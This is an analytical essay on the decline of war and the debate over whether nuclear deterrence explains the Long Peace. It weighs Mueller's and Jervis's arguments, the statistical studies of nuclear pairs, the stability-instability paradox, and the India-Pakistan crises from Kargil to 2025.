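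Battle deaths are an imperfect measure too. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that better military medicine has turned many deaths into injuries, so fighting has declined less than the death counts suggest. Spagat and colleagues reply that war does less harm when more wounded soldiers survive. They also point out that counts of battle deaths exclude deaths from disease and famine, which used to kill far more people in wars than they do now. In the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, about 100,000 soldiers died in battle according to Project Mars, but the total death toll was probably in the tens of millions.

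### Deaths per person and wars per pair of states

The world had about 1.3 billion people in 1850 and has more than 8 billion now. A war that killed a million people would have killed about 79 of every 100,000 people in 1850, but would kill about 12 today. If wars killed the same number of people in every century, deaths per person would still fall steeply.

In van Weezel's study of 570 wars, the evidence for a decline depends on whether battle deaths are adjusted for world population. Using the unadjusted number of deaths, he estimated that the probability of a decline, averaged across wars of different sizes, was at most 37%, whichever year he chose as the turning point. When he divided deaths by world population, a decline became likely, and his best estimate of when it began was 1947.

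Clauset objects that dividing war deaths by world population assumes everyone contributes equally to war, which would imply that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen more violent. But people who worry about their own chance of dying in a war reasonably care about deaths per person, just as they care more about the murder rate than the number of murders.

Deaths per person are less useful for judging technology. If the population triples and the same wars kill the same number of people, each person's risk falls by two thirds, although nobody has prevented any deaths. But a larger population may also lead to more wars, in which case a constant number of wars would be a sign of progress. Richardson thought so, and in one of his models the number of wars grew with world population raised to the power of 0.57, so tripling the population would increase wars by about 87%. He found a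 slight decrease instead, and cautiously took it as a hint that people had become less warlike.

Dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of states, which researchers call dyads, can create an even larger decline. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs, but the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528. If the number of wars stays the same, the rate per pair falls by more than 90%. But not all of the new pairs are equally likely to fight. Bolivia and Nepal, for example, have nothing to fight about and no practical way to reach each other. The rate per pair may therefore fall only because empires have broken up into many small countries.

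### Wars between great powers

The evidence of a decline is much clearer for great powers. They were at war 95% of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, according to *The Past and Future of War*. Since 1945 they have fought each other directly in at most one war, the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought from 1950 to 1953. Some people date the peace from 1945 because they think China was still too weak to count as a great power, while others date it from 1953.

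The historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period the Long Peace in 1986. He wrote that the same decades had seen "a whole series of protracted and devastating limited wars", but he was surprised that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided fighting each other despite so many provocations.

Such a long peace would be very unlikely if great powers still fought as often as they used to. Levy (1994), in *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815*, counts a war only if great powers fought on both sides and battle deaths averaged at least 1,000 a year. Levy also calculated that, given the record of the past five centuries, the chance of no war between the leading states from 1945 to 1989 was about 0.5%. That probability implies an average of roughly one such war every eight years.

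But great powers may have begun to fight each other less often long before 1945. *Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025), a working paper from Royal Holloway, University of London, tested this with Levy's data on western Europe since 1495. It found a sustained fall in how often great-power wars began there, starting well before the Second World War. Long periods of peace between great powers had also occurred before 1945, including the 43 years from 1871 to 1914.

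If the rate had already fallen before 1945, the average over five centuries is the wrong basis for comparison. Suppose wars between great powers had been starting only once every 40 years on average. The chance of 44 years without one would then be about 33%, and the chance of 73 years, from 1953 to 2026, would be about 16%. The peace would still be somewhat lucky, but explaining it would not require a special cause that began in 1945.

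The Royal Holloway study measures how often wars began, not how many people they killed. Europe's two deadliest wars came late in this decline, so fewer wars between great powers did not mean fewer deaths. The study also covers only western Europe, but the most dangerous rivalry after 1945 was between the United States and the Soviet Union. The decline began before nuclear weapons existed, so they cannot have caused it, but they may still have prevented a third world war.

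## How much of the peace between great powers is due to nuclear weapons?

Governments with nuclear weapons still credit them with preventing a world war. On 24 June 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told a Moscow conference that "apart from nuclear deterrence, there is nothing left in the world", according to Xinhua's *Nuclear deterrence only force preventing global war* (2026). He added that deterrence gives no protection against regional wars. Russia had an interest in saying this, because it was fighting one in Ukraine and wanted NATO to stay out. But many American strategists hold a similar view. One premise of mainstream American nuclear strategy, according to Panda's *Logics of Arming* (2026), is that the deterrent effect is "unknowable with precision, but nonzero". Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is more doubtful and argues that nobody really knows why there has been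 no thermonuclear war.

People disagree about how much of the peace between great powers would have existed without nuclear weapons, especially if these powers had begun to fight each other less often long before 1945. Hardly anyone claims that the weapons have had no effect on the leaders who could use them.

### Gaddis's list of causes

Gaddis gave nuclear weapons as only one of the causes of the Long Peace. He began with bipolarity, the division of the world between two states much stronger than any others. Two rivals can watch each other more easily than five can, and neither depends on an ally whose defection would upset the balance. He also thought it helped that the United States and the Soviet Union were far apart and traded little, which left them with few everyday matters to quarrel about.

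Gaddis argued that nuclear weapons helped keep the peace by making leaders pessimistic about war. Governments have often started wars they expected to win quickly, but he thought few could expect that of a nuclear war. He gave almost as much attention to reconnaissance satellites, which from the 1960s let each side count the other's missiles and made a surprise attack harder to prepare. In the bargaining model, satellites reduce private information by providing evidence that the other side cannot easily fake. A technology for gathering information may therefore have helped keep the peace, though neither side used it to communicate with the other.

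The other causes Gaddis gave were political. Both governments became less eager to destroy each other's system, and they developed unwritten rules, such as leaving each other's sphere of influence alone and never letting their troops fight each other directly. He wrote, in a line quoted by Foreign Affairs, that the postwar nations "lucked into a system of international relations" that worked.

According to E-International Relations, the political scientists Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld complained in 1991 that Gaddis looked only at direct war between the superpowers. Gaddis would probably have accepted this, since he was describing a stable system, not an absence of violence.

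The great powers still did not fight each other after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so the peace no longer depended on the balance of power between the two superpowers, which International Policy Digest treats as his key explanation. That balance may have helped during the Cold War, but nuclear weapons were present both then and afterwards.

### Mueller's case that the peace would have held anyway

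Nuclear weapons can only have prevented a third world war if one would otherwise have happened. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, Mueller (1988) denied that it would have, arguing that the postwar world might have turned out much the same if nuclear weapons had never been invented.

The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, mostly with conventional weapons, and the leaders who had lived through it did not want to repeat it. Mueller acknowledged the objection that the memory of the First World War had not prevented the Second. He answered that most countries did learn the lesson in 1918, and that Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States would probably never have started another world war. Germany, Japan and Italy started the second one because they wanted territory. After 1945 only two of the victors were able to start a world war, and both were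 fairly content with what they had. Mueller remarked that even Hitler might have been satisfied with the empire Stalin controlled, except for the division of Germany.

Mueller also thought Soviet ideology made a great war less likely. Soviet leaders expected capitalism to fall eventually, so they had no need to risk everything on an invasion and preferred subversion, revolution and economic pressure. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he never heard Stalin talk of preparing to attack another country, by which he presumably meant a major one. A former Soviet leader's memoirs are poor evidence for this, but Mueller also cites Western officials who opposed Stalin. George Kennan, the American diplomat who devised the policy of containing Soviet power, never believed the Soviet Union would have overrun Western Europe if the bomb had not existed.

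Mueller thought American industrial capacity would have deterred Stalin even if he had been tempted to seize Western Europe. During the war the United States raised industrial production by 15% a year while 8 million men were in the forces. It sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks, 16 million pairs of boots and enough food to give every Soviet soldier more than half a pound a day. Stalin therefore knew that if he seized Western Europe he would be in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with large conquests but no way to stop the Americans from building up their forces and coming back.

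#### The Korean War and the crises

Mueller used the Korean War to argue that the bomb mattered little. In 1950 the United States had a vast lead in atomic weapons, and Stalin still approved or at least accepted North Korea's attack on the South. The Americans fought back because they remembered the 1930s, when small conquests had led to larger ones. Mueller argued that this response, which did not require nuclear weapons, taught Soviet leaders that even a limited attack on a place of minor importance could become a large war, so they did not try another.

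He made the same argument about the crises over Berlin, Taiwan, Cuba and the Middle East. President Truman believed his nuclear threat had got Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, and President Eisenhower believed his had got China to negotiate seriously over Korea in 1953. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, re-examined both cases and found that neither president had communicated his threat very clearly. The manoeuvres of the Iranian government and the death of Stalin seemed to matter more.

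Mueller compared nuclear war to a jump from the 50th floor and another world war to a jump from the 5th. The first is more frightening, he argued, but nobody who finds life even slightly satisfying will do either. He called the peace "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. He allowed that nuclear weapons would make war less likely if another Hitler took power or a crisis of unprecedented size broke out, and described them as extra insurance against an unlikely calamity.

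That is a larger concession than it seems, because even a small yearly chance of another world war could account for many expected deaths over many decades. If the chance was 0.5% a year, a weapon that removed it would have had about a one-in-three chance of preventing a war over eighty years (1 − 0.995^80 = 0.33).

Mueller's argument that contentment kept the peace has also weakened. It was reasonable in 1988, when both superpowers mostly wanted to keep what they had. Russia now openly rejects the borders left by the Soviet collapse, and China claims Taiwan. Neither has attacked the United States or its treaty allies in Europe and Asia, but contentment with the existing order cannot be the reason.

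### Jervis's reply

In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a comment published alongside Mueller's article, Jervis agreed that conventional war between modern states would be terrible. But he thought nuclear war differed in three ways that matter to a leader: it would do far more damage, would do it to both sides, and could be over in hours or days.

He thought the comparison with the two floors hid the second of these. The Second World War destroyed the governments that started it, but most Germans and Japanese survived and many went on to prosper. The Allies won, and although Britain and France came out poorer and weaker, they were far better off than if they had let Hitler win. Jervis suggested that Soviet leaders may have thought even their enormous losses worth the power they gained. One side can hope to win a conventional war, but after an all-out nuclear war both would wish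 they had made whatever concessions would have prevented it.

Without nuclear weapons, Jervis argued, governments would also have spent the Cold War looking for ways to win quickly and with few losses. Long wars of attrition are common but not inevitable. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, and Israel defeated three neighbours in six days in 1967. Over several decades, one side might well have convinced itself that it had found a way to do the same.

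This matters because leaders can be too confident. As in the example of the seized province, a leader who would gain 10 from an attack but lose 1,000 in a nuclear war should hold back even when 99% sure of success. If failure meant only a war of attrition and a loss of 50, a leader who was 90% sure of success would expect to gain by attacking (9 − 5 = 4). The 5th floor is high enough to deter leaders who expect an attack to fail, but the extra 45 floors also deter those who are almost certain it will succeed.

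Jervis and Mueller disagreed mostly about how confident of victory Cold War leaders might have become without nuclear weapons. Jervis pointed out that for many years most American officials believed the Soviet Union could win a conventional war in Europe at low cost. Mueller doubted that the Soviet army had ever been strong enough for that. Evidence that emerged after the Cold War gives some support to each. A Czechoslovak war plan from 1964, found in the archives, had Warsaw Pact troops reaching Lyon on the ninth day, after both sides had used nuclear weapons. Generals could evidently imagine a quick victory even in a nuclear war. But the plan began with a NATO attack, and nobody has found evidence that Soviet leaders decided to invade Western Europe and then held back for fear of nuclear weapons.

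Jervis is more convincing than Mueller about what nuclear weapons can do. Mueller's strongest point is that they may not have been needed, because a deterrent prevents nothing if nobody was going to attack. Crediting the bomb for caution in every crisis is also a problem, because the most dangerous crisis, in Cuba in 1962, was about nuclear missiles and would not have taken place in that form without them.

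### Trade, democracy, alliances and the norm against conquest

Explanations of the Long Peace other than nuclear weapons are persuasive for some pairs of countries and almost useless for others. France and Germany had fought three wars in seventy years before 1945, and a fourth now seems absurd. The peace between them is a large part of the peace between great powers, but it is mostly not what Mueller and Jervis disagree about.

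| Possible cause of peace | France and West Germany | United States and Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the world wars | Yes | Yes |
| Both democracies | Yes | No |
| Heavy trade with each other | Yes | No |
| Members of the same alliance | Yes, from 1955 | No |
| Acceptance of the postwar borders | Largely | Largely |
| Both had nuclear weapons | No | Yes, from 1949 |

Democracy, trade and a shared alliance are enough to explain why France and West Germany remained at peace. Democracies have very rarely fought each other, and war between close trading partners destroys business on both sides. Nuclear weapons contributed at most indirectly, through American protection, which let West Germany do without a bomb of its own and made its neighbours less afraid of it.

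None of these causes applies to the two superpowers. They traded too little for trade to have restrained them, and trade did not prevent war in 1914, when Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers. An essay in Foreign Affairs makes a similar objection to the idea that the American-led liberal order produced seven decades of peace, because for the first four the world was divided between two hostile camps.

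The effect of alliances is harder to separate from that of nuclear weapons. NATO made clear that an attack on West Germany would mean war with the United States, which removed one of the main uncertainties of 1914. Mueller argued that these alliances reflected the lessons of the 1930s and would have formed without nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but from the 1950s NATO relied on nuclear threats to make up for its smaller armies, so it is impossible to say how well the alliance would have deterred the Soviet Union without those threats.

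The norm against conquest applies to all countries, with or without nuclear weapons. The American law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro trace it to a 1928 treaty in which most of the world's governments renounced war. Germany, Italy and Japan all signed the treaty, so signing was clearly not enough to establish the norm. After 1945, however, outright conquest of whole countries became rare even where nobody had nuclear weapons. South American states have not fought a large war against each other since the war between Bolivia and Paraguay ended in 1935. If nuclear weapons were the main reason for peace, it would be hard to explain why peace also spread so widely among countries without them.

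The 1969 clash between the Soviet Union and China is a better test of these explanations than most cases. Both were communist dictatorships with nuclear weapons. They disagreed about their border, had stopped cooperating as allies and traded little. In March their troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river and killed dozens of each other's soldiers. Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear sites, and by the autumn the two governments were negotiating. Democracy, trade and satisfaction with the border cannot explain why the fighting did not become a war, so fear probably does, though not necessarily fear of nuclear weapons above all. China's arsenal was still tiny, and Mueller cites the Soviet historian Roy Medvedev, who wrote that Soviet leaders feared a war with an enormous and fanatical population.

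#### Do attacks on nuclear states count against deterrence?

Steven Pinker and other sceptics point out that countries without nuclear weapons have attacked countries that had them, as Egypt and Syria did in 1973 and Argentina did in 1982. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, objects in *Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2015) that Argentina's rulers had assumed Britain would not respond with force at all, and that Britain had not tried to deter them because it didn't realise it needed to. Freedman thinks researchers should look for wars that did not happen, or stayed small, because of nuclear weapons. He suggests that Egypt and Syria may have accepted limits in 1973 because they knew the nuclear risk would grow if Israel's survival was in danger.

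Freedman is right that the Falklands War is weak evidence on whether nuclear weapons prevent wars between nuclear powers. But his approach makes it very hard to test whether they do. If an attack on a nuclear state shows only that nobody tried to deter it, and any war that didn't happen might be a success for deterrence, almost any history would fit. His own explanation combines norms and fear. He thinks a peace based on shared norms is good to have but needs fear behind it, because norms tend to give way during a long war. For example, bombing cities was widely considered unacceptable in 1939 but was routine by 1945.

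### The 2.7 million figure

Researchers have tried to avoid relying on the history of the Cold War alone by using statistics. They usually treat each pair of states in each year as one observation, called a dyad-year. This gives them hundreds of thousands of observations, which they use to compare pairs in which both states, one or neither had nuclear weapons.

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that the odds of war "precipitously drop" when both states have nuclear weapons. When only one has them, militarized disputes and wars were more likely. (A militarized dispute is a threat, display or use of force between states, and most end well short of war.) The results seemed to support both Waltz's claim that nuclear weapons make their owners cautious with each other and the fear of Waltz's critics that the spread of the bomb would be dangerous wherever one side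 got it first.

The earlier work found a suspiciously large drop in the risk of war. According to *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015), it implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Bell and Miller repeated the analysis with methods they considered more appropriate and found no significant difference. In *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation* (2013), they had already argued that a computational error exaggerated the effect by a factor of several million.

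#### Why the estimate breaks down

Studies of this kind generally use logistic regression, in which each characteristic of a pair multiplies the odds of war by some factor. A computer finds the factors that best fit the data, but this works badly when a group of pairs has no wars.

Pairs of nuclear states accumulated about 1,115 dyad-years from 1954 to 2010. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary pairs start one war in every 5,000 dyad-years. The table shows the probability that no nuclear pair would have gone to war under different assumptions about the bomb's effect.

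| Assumed effect on the risk of war | Chance of no war in 1,115 dyad-years |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 10 times lower | 97.8% |
| 100 times lower | 99.8% |
| 2.7 million times lower | 99.99999% |

The fit always improves as the assumed effect gets larger, so the best estimate is infinite, a problem statisticians call separation. The computer keeps increasing the factor until the fit barely improves, then reports the number it has reached. A factor of 2.7 million therefore mainly reflects where the calculation stopped. The table shows that a factor of 100, or even no effect, fits the data almost as well.

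The Kargil war of 1999 between India and Pakistan was close to the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, and the Correlates of War list includes it. If it counts, nuclear pairs had one war in 1,115 dyad-years, more than four times the rate assumed here for ordinary pairs. An estimate in the millions is possible only if the data contain no war between two nuclear states, so the data behind that estimate cannot have included Kargil as one.

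If Kargil does not count, researchers need another way to get a finite answer. A simple one is to add half an imaginary war to each group. For the nuclear pairs, this gives a rate of one war in about 2,230 dyad-years, again higher than the assumed rate for everyone else. This addition alone can therefore change the estimate from near-perfect peace to a slightly raised risk of war. Carlisle Rainey, a political scientist who studies this problem, warned in 2016 that the most common automatic remedy can make effects look too small.

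The finding of no significant effect is therefore much weaker than it sounds. There were no wars in 1,115 dyad-years, so by the usual 95% standard the true rate could be anything from zero to about one in 370 per dyad-year. That range is consistent with nuclear weapons having abolished war between their owners, and also with their having made it 13 times more likely. Bell and Miller showed that the statistical evidence for a huge effect was unsound, but they could not show that there was no effect.

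### Whom should the nuclear powers be compared with?

Many of those 1,115 dyad-years are of little use for testing whether nuclear weapons prevent war. Pairs made up of the United States, Britain and France account for 159 of them, or one in seven, and nobody thinks the bomb kept Britain from attacking France. Pairs such as Israel and China had no reason to fight either. Most of the non-nuclear pairs they are compared with, such as Bolivia and Nepal, are also very unlikely to fight.

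It makes more sense to look at pairs that might have gone to war. The five most hostile pairs of nuclear states, including the two superpowers and India and Pakistan, had about 193 dyad-years between 1954 and 2010. If each of these pairs had a 1% chance per year of starting a war without nuclear weapons, the chance of no war at all would have been about 14% (0.99^193), compared with 80% for the whole group.

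Suppose someone starts by assigning a 50% chance that nuclear weapons have no effect on the risk of war and a 50% chance that they reduce it to a tenth.

| Evidence | Chance if weapons have no effect | Chance if they cut the risk to a tenth | Belief in the effect rises or falls from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear pairs, no war | 80% | 98% | 55% |
| Five hostile pairs, no war | 14% | 82% | 85% |
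| Five hostile pairs, Kargil counted as one war | 28% | 16% | 36% |

The evidence in the first row barely changes the person's mind, while the evidence in the second makes the effect quite likely. In the third, one small war in the Himalayas turns the same record into mild evidence against the effect. All the rates are assumptions, and different ones would give different answers. For example, if bitter rivals would have fought at a rate of 3% a year without the bomb, 193 years with no war, or only one, would be very hard to explain as luck.

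To choose a rate of war for the superpowers, a researcher therefore has to decide how likely they would have been to fight without nuclear weapons, which is the same historical question Mueller and Jervis disagreed about.

We can also start from disputes, since two states that are threatening or using force clearly have something to fight over. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, count 46 militarized disputes between nuclear states from 1950 to 1992, none of which became a war. If one dispute in 25 normally did, the chance of seeing no wars in 46 disputes would be about 15%, almost the same as for the five hostile pairs. But this comparison leaves out every dispute that fear of nuclear war prevented from starting, so it could miss much of the weapons' effect.

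India and Pakistan allow a comparison of the same two countries before and after they tested nuclear weapons in 1998. They fought wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971. Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) lists the 1999 Kargil conflict and five later crises up to May 2025, but concludes that nuclear deterrence has undoubtedly helped to prevent a full-scale war. At the earlier rate of three wars in 51 years, 28 years without a full-scale war would happen by chance about 19% of the time. The two countries had also gone 27 years without a war before the tests. Both may have had some ability to build a bomb for part of that time, but losing what is now Bangladesh in the 1971 war could equally have made Pakistan more careful.

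### Are nuclear states attacked less often?

Disputes are far more common than wars, so they can support firmer conclusions, though only about less serious conflict. Bell and Miller found that pairs of states in which only one had nuclear weapons had more low-level conflict, but not more war. They thought this was because states widen their interests once they have nuclear weapons, and so get into disputes in more places. They found less support for the idea that such states rely on their weapons for protection while they attack stronger opponents.

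*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023), by Kyungwon Suh, challenges the finding that nuclear states are more aggressive. Suh argues that the finding depends heavily on including every pair of states in the world and on pooling them, which means assuming that they differ only in ways the researcher has measured.

Pooling can even reverse the apparent effect of nuclear weapons. A powerful country with a large navy and many allies might be in two disputes a year before it builds a bomb and 1.5 a year afterwards, while ordinary countries are in 0.2. A pooled comparison of nuclear and non-nuclear states would then suggest that the bomb multiplies disputes by more than seven, even though this country's disputes fell by a quarter. Researchers control for wealth and military strength to reduce the problem, but they cannot measure everything that leads the United States or Russia to have more disputes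 than Portugal.

When Suh allowed for such differences in other ways, the evidence that nuclear states start more disputes became much weaker, but the finding that other states were less likely to target them held up well. *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons* (Suh, 2022) suggests that this is because a nuclear threat is more believable from a country defending its own territory than from one trying to take someone else's.

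This is better evidence of deterrence than the absence of wars between nuclear states because it rests on many more events, but it has limits. Only about ten countries have ever had nuclear weapons, and the most important, the United States, has had them since 1945. Governments also tend to start building the bomb when they feel threatened and finish years later, when the danger may have passed for other reasons. And a finding about all militarized disputes, most of which involve warnings, patrols or seized fishing boats, cannot be used to estimate how many great wars nuclear weapons prevented.

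### Does the choice of nuclear strategy matter?

If nuclear weapons keep the peace through fear, some ways of deploying them and threatening to use them might work better than others. *Nuclear credibility in theory and in practice* (Melanie Sisson, Brookings, 2026) compares American nuclear strategies by the number of nuclear crises that occurred under each. Crises are common enough to count, whereas there are no wars to study.

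Comparisons like this are difficult because presidents choose their strategies with current dangers in mind. In the 1950s the United States threatened massive nuclear retaliation and went through crises over Korea, Taiwan and Berlin. The threats may have provoked some of these crises or kept them from getting worse, or Eisenhower may have relied on threats because the decade was already dangerous. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), scholars also disagree about how such crises work, though they usually treat them as following one logic.

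Some analysts think the side with more or better weapons usually gets its way, so they want the United States to seek nuclear superiority. Preble and Ruiz (2026) reject this in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, and argue that people overstate how much nuclear weapons influence crises at all. If they are right about superiority, any peace the weapons have brought came from the first few hundred that could survive an attack. In that case, the tens of thousands more that the United States and the Soviet Union built would have made a war deadlier without making it less likely.

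## Did nuclear weapons push violence into smaller and indirect wars?

In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that two states may fight small wars more readily once they are sure that neither will start a nuclear one. He wrote that "stability in the strategic nuclear balance tends to destabilize the conventional balance". The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart had made much the same point in 1956. Strategists now call this idea the stability–instability paradox. If the idea is right, some of the violence that nuclear weapons prevented between great powers may have reappeared in smaller wars.

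Suppose a state would gain 10 by seizing a border district and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. By Waltz's reasoning, it should hold back unless it puts the risk of nuclear war below about 1%. If both sides then acquire missiles that would survive a surprise attack, neither has a reason to fire early. If the state's estimate of the risk therefore falls from 2% to 0.2%, its expected loss falls from 20 to 2, which is less than the gain of 10, and the seizure looks worthwhile.

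During the Cold War, American strategists worried that Soviet leaders would reason this way about Western Europe. Some wanted to tie any war there more closely to a nuclear one, which in effect meant making nuclear war more likely. Kroenig and Trager point out that these strategists called this "coupling" and avoided the word "destabilize."

In 1984 Jervis doubted that Soviet leaders could count on a war staying small, because a challenger could not be sure "the situation would remain under control". A leader who puts the risk at 0.2% is guessing, and if the true figure is ten times higher, seizing the district is again not worth the risk.

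Snyder's argument can explain why nuclear weapons fail to prevent small wars, but not why they would cause extra ones. If the risk of nuclear war fell to zero, seizing the district would be just as tempting as it would be if neither state had nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons could cause extra wars if they protected the attacker. Powell described this possibility in a 2015 model, with Pakistan as his example. Suppose Pakistan would gain 10 by seizing a ridge in Kashmir. Without nuclear weapons, India would respond with an invasion, and Pakistan would lose 50. With them, India would fear that an invasion would turn nuclear, so it would fight only for the ridge. Pakistan would then lose 5, which is less than it would gain from the seizure.

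The two arguments share a name but have opposite implications. In Snyder's version, a safer nuclear balance encourages small wars. In Powell's, it discourages them, because India holds back only while the balance is dangerous.

### Do nuclear rivals have more small conflicts?

Kroenig and Trager tested Snyder's version in a working paper. They looked only at pairs of nuclear states between 1950 and 1992 and called a pair stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Stable pairs had a militarized dispute in 10% of years, compared with 4% for unstable pairs. If stability made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 0.4% of the time.

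After controlling for trade, distance, democracy and military strength, they estimated that stability raised the chance of a dispute by 952%. For a hypothetical average pair, the yearly risk rises from 0.05% to 0.5%, but the second number is very uncertain and could be anywhere from almost zero to 3.4%. The simple comparison gives a better idea of the scale. At the lower rate, the stable pairs would have had about 18 fewer disputes over their 306 years (306 × 0.06). None of the disputes in the data became a war.

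Rivalry may also cause stability, because states build long-range missiles against countries they expect to quarrel with. Kroenig and Trager tried to rule this out by excluding the main nuclear rivals, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, and the result held. When they instead adjusted for how likely each pair was to become stable, the estimated increase fell to about 400%. There is reasonable evidence that disputes were more common in stable pairs, but much weaker evidence that stability caused them.

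This comparison also leaves out states without nuclear weapons, so it cannot show whether those weapons increased small conflicts overall. Bell and Miller included such states and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly more or less belligerent at low levels of conflict.

Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that such studies have given mixed results because they overlook indirect conflict, in which rivals fight through others. They added a measure of indirect conflict to existing data and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. This is the most direct statistical support for displacement, because indirect conflict is what one would expect to replace a war between nuclear powers.

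But most nuclear states are powerful, with allies, money and intelligence services in many parts of the world. The United States and the Soviet Union would probably have armed each other's enemies even if neither had built a bomb. An increase in indirect conflict also need not mean many more deaths. *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast episode with Atwell and Logan, describes indirect conflict as including proxy war, help for foreign armies, covert action and cyber operations. Deaths can range from none in a cyber operation to a million in a proxy war.

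### A comparison for rivals that have no equal

Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, object to comparing nuclear rivals with all other pairs of states. They scored conflict between pairs of states from 0 to 6 for each year from 1954 to 2010. Pairs of nuclear states averaged 0.25, and pairs without nuclear weapons averaged 0.01. But most pairs without nuclear weapons were never likely to fight, and the nuclear average depends on a few bitter rivalries. India and Pakistan averaged 3.54, while 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs had no conflict.

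No real pair of countries closely resembles India and Pakistan without the bomb, so Bailo and Goldsmith constructed one. Their method, called synthetic control, works like this:

1. Choose two rivals and the year in which both had nuclear weapons.
2. Score their conflict in every year, counting both the use of force and deaths, and take a five-year average to smooth out the spikes.
3. Collect between 17 and 27 other pairs with similar histories of conflict, leaving out any in which both states had nuclear weapons.
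4. Have a computer mix these pairs in the proportions that best reproduce the real rivals' conflict before the chosen year, using information such as distance, trade and military strength.
5. Keep the proportions fixed and compare the mixture with the real rivals after that year.

For India and Pakistan, the best mixture was 56.5% Egypt and Israel, 32.4% Greece and Turkey, 10.6% Nicaragua and Costa Rica, and a very small share of Chile and Argentina. If the first three pairs scored 1, 2 and 0 in some year, the imaginary India and Pakistan would score about 1.2.

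| Rivals | Both nuclear from | Conflict afterwards, compared with the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | Much higher |
| China and India | 1988 | About the same, close to zero |
| North Korea and United States | 2006 | Lower, with only four years of data |

Only India and Pakistan fit the paradox. Bailo and Goldsmith suspect that even this is weak support, since scholars chose to study that rivalry partly because it seemed to fit. They also checked whether Powell's version did better, which predicts more conflict when the weaker state cares more about the dispute. They judged that both Pakistan and North Korea cared more, but North Korea did not fit the prediction.

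The result for India and Pakistan has other problems. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979, so more than half of the comparison comes from a pair that had settled its main dispute. An insurgency also broke out in Indian Kashmir at the end of the 1980s, after an election that many Kashmiris believed the authorities had rigged, so India and Pakistan might well have clashed more in the 1990s even without nuclear weapons.

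The scoring matters even more when asking whether violence shifted into smaller or indirect wars, because it treats every conflict with at least 1,000 deaths in a year as equally deadly. The wars of 1965 and 1971 each killed many more soldiers than the Kargil war of 1999, but Kargil gets a higher five-year average because the years before it were also violent. The score can therefore rise even when fewer people die in battle.

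Bailo and Goldsmith could not use their method for the older nuclear rivalries, because there were too few years to study before both sides had the bomb. They did plot conflict between those states over time. Conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union rose after the Americans got the bomb in 1945, with no clear further jump once the Soviet Union had one too. Conflict between China and the Soviet Union rose after China's first test in 1964, then subsided about two decades later.

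The case of China and India has become less clear since the data ended in 2010. More than twenty soldiers died in fighting on their border in 2020, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). Nobody used a gun, and most died from blows, falls or cold.

### India and Pakistan from Kargil to May 2025

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In February 1999 their prime ministers met in Lahore and spoke of peace, while Pakistan's army was already preparing an attack. That spring 800 to 1,000 Pakistani soldiers occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. Pakistan claimed that they were Kashmiri militants. India fought its way uphill and sent in its air force, but ordered the pilots not to cross the line. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people and ended in July, after President Clinton refused to support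 Pakistan.

Scholars disagree about why India did not cross the Line of Control. S. Paul Kapur cites India's army chief, who said that political leaders wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly replies that a government with an angry public and an election ahead would not have held back for that reason, so it must have feared nuclear war. Bailo and Goldsmith think the evidence cannot settle this. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, treats the episode as confirming that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious. That may be true of India's response, but it does not seem to fit Pakistan's decision to attack.

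In August 1965, Pakistan sent infiltrators into Indian Kashmir, much as it did in 1999, and followed up with a tank attack. India then invaded Pakistan itself, towards Lahore, and thousands of soldiers died. The two provocations were not identical, but the earlier one suggests that Pakistan did not need the protection of nuclear weapons to try to take Kashmir by stealth. In 1999, nuclear weapons may have done more to restrain India's response than to encourage Pakistan's attack. If so, they reduced the number of deaths in that conflict.

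In 1984, before either country had a nuclear arsenal, Indian troops also seized disputed heights in Kashmir, above the Siachen glacier. Pervez Musharraf, the general behind the Kargil operation, later compared it to the Siachen occupation. Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, rejects the comparison in his Nautilus Institute report because Siachen lay beyond the point where the agreed line ended.

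The later crises began with attacks by militants, whom India linked to groups based in Pakistan.

| Year | Attack in India or Indian Kashmir | India's military response |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Parliament in Delhi, then an army camp | Mobilised its army but did not invade |
| 2008 | Mumbai, 174 dead | None |
| 2016 | Army base at Uri, 19 soldiers dead | Raids just across the Line of Control |
| 2019 | Convoy at Pulwama, at least 40 dead | Air strike at Balakot, outside Kashmir |
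| 2025 | Tourists at Pahalgam, 26 dead | Missiles and drones deep inside Pakistan |

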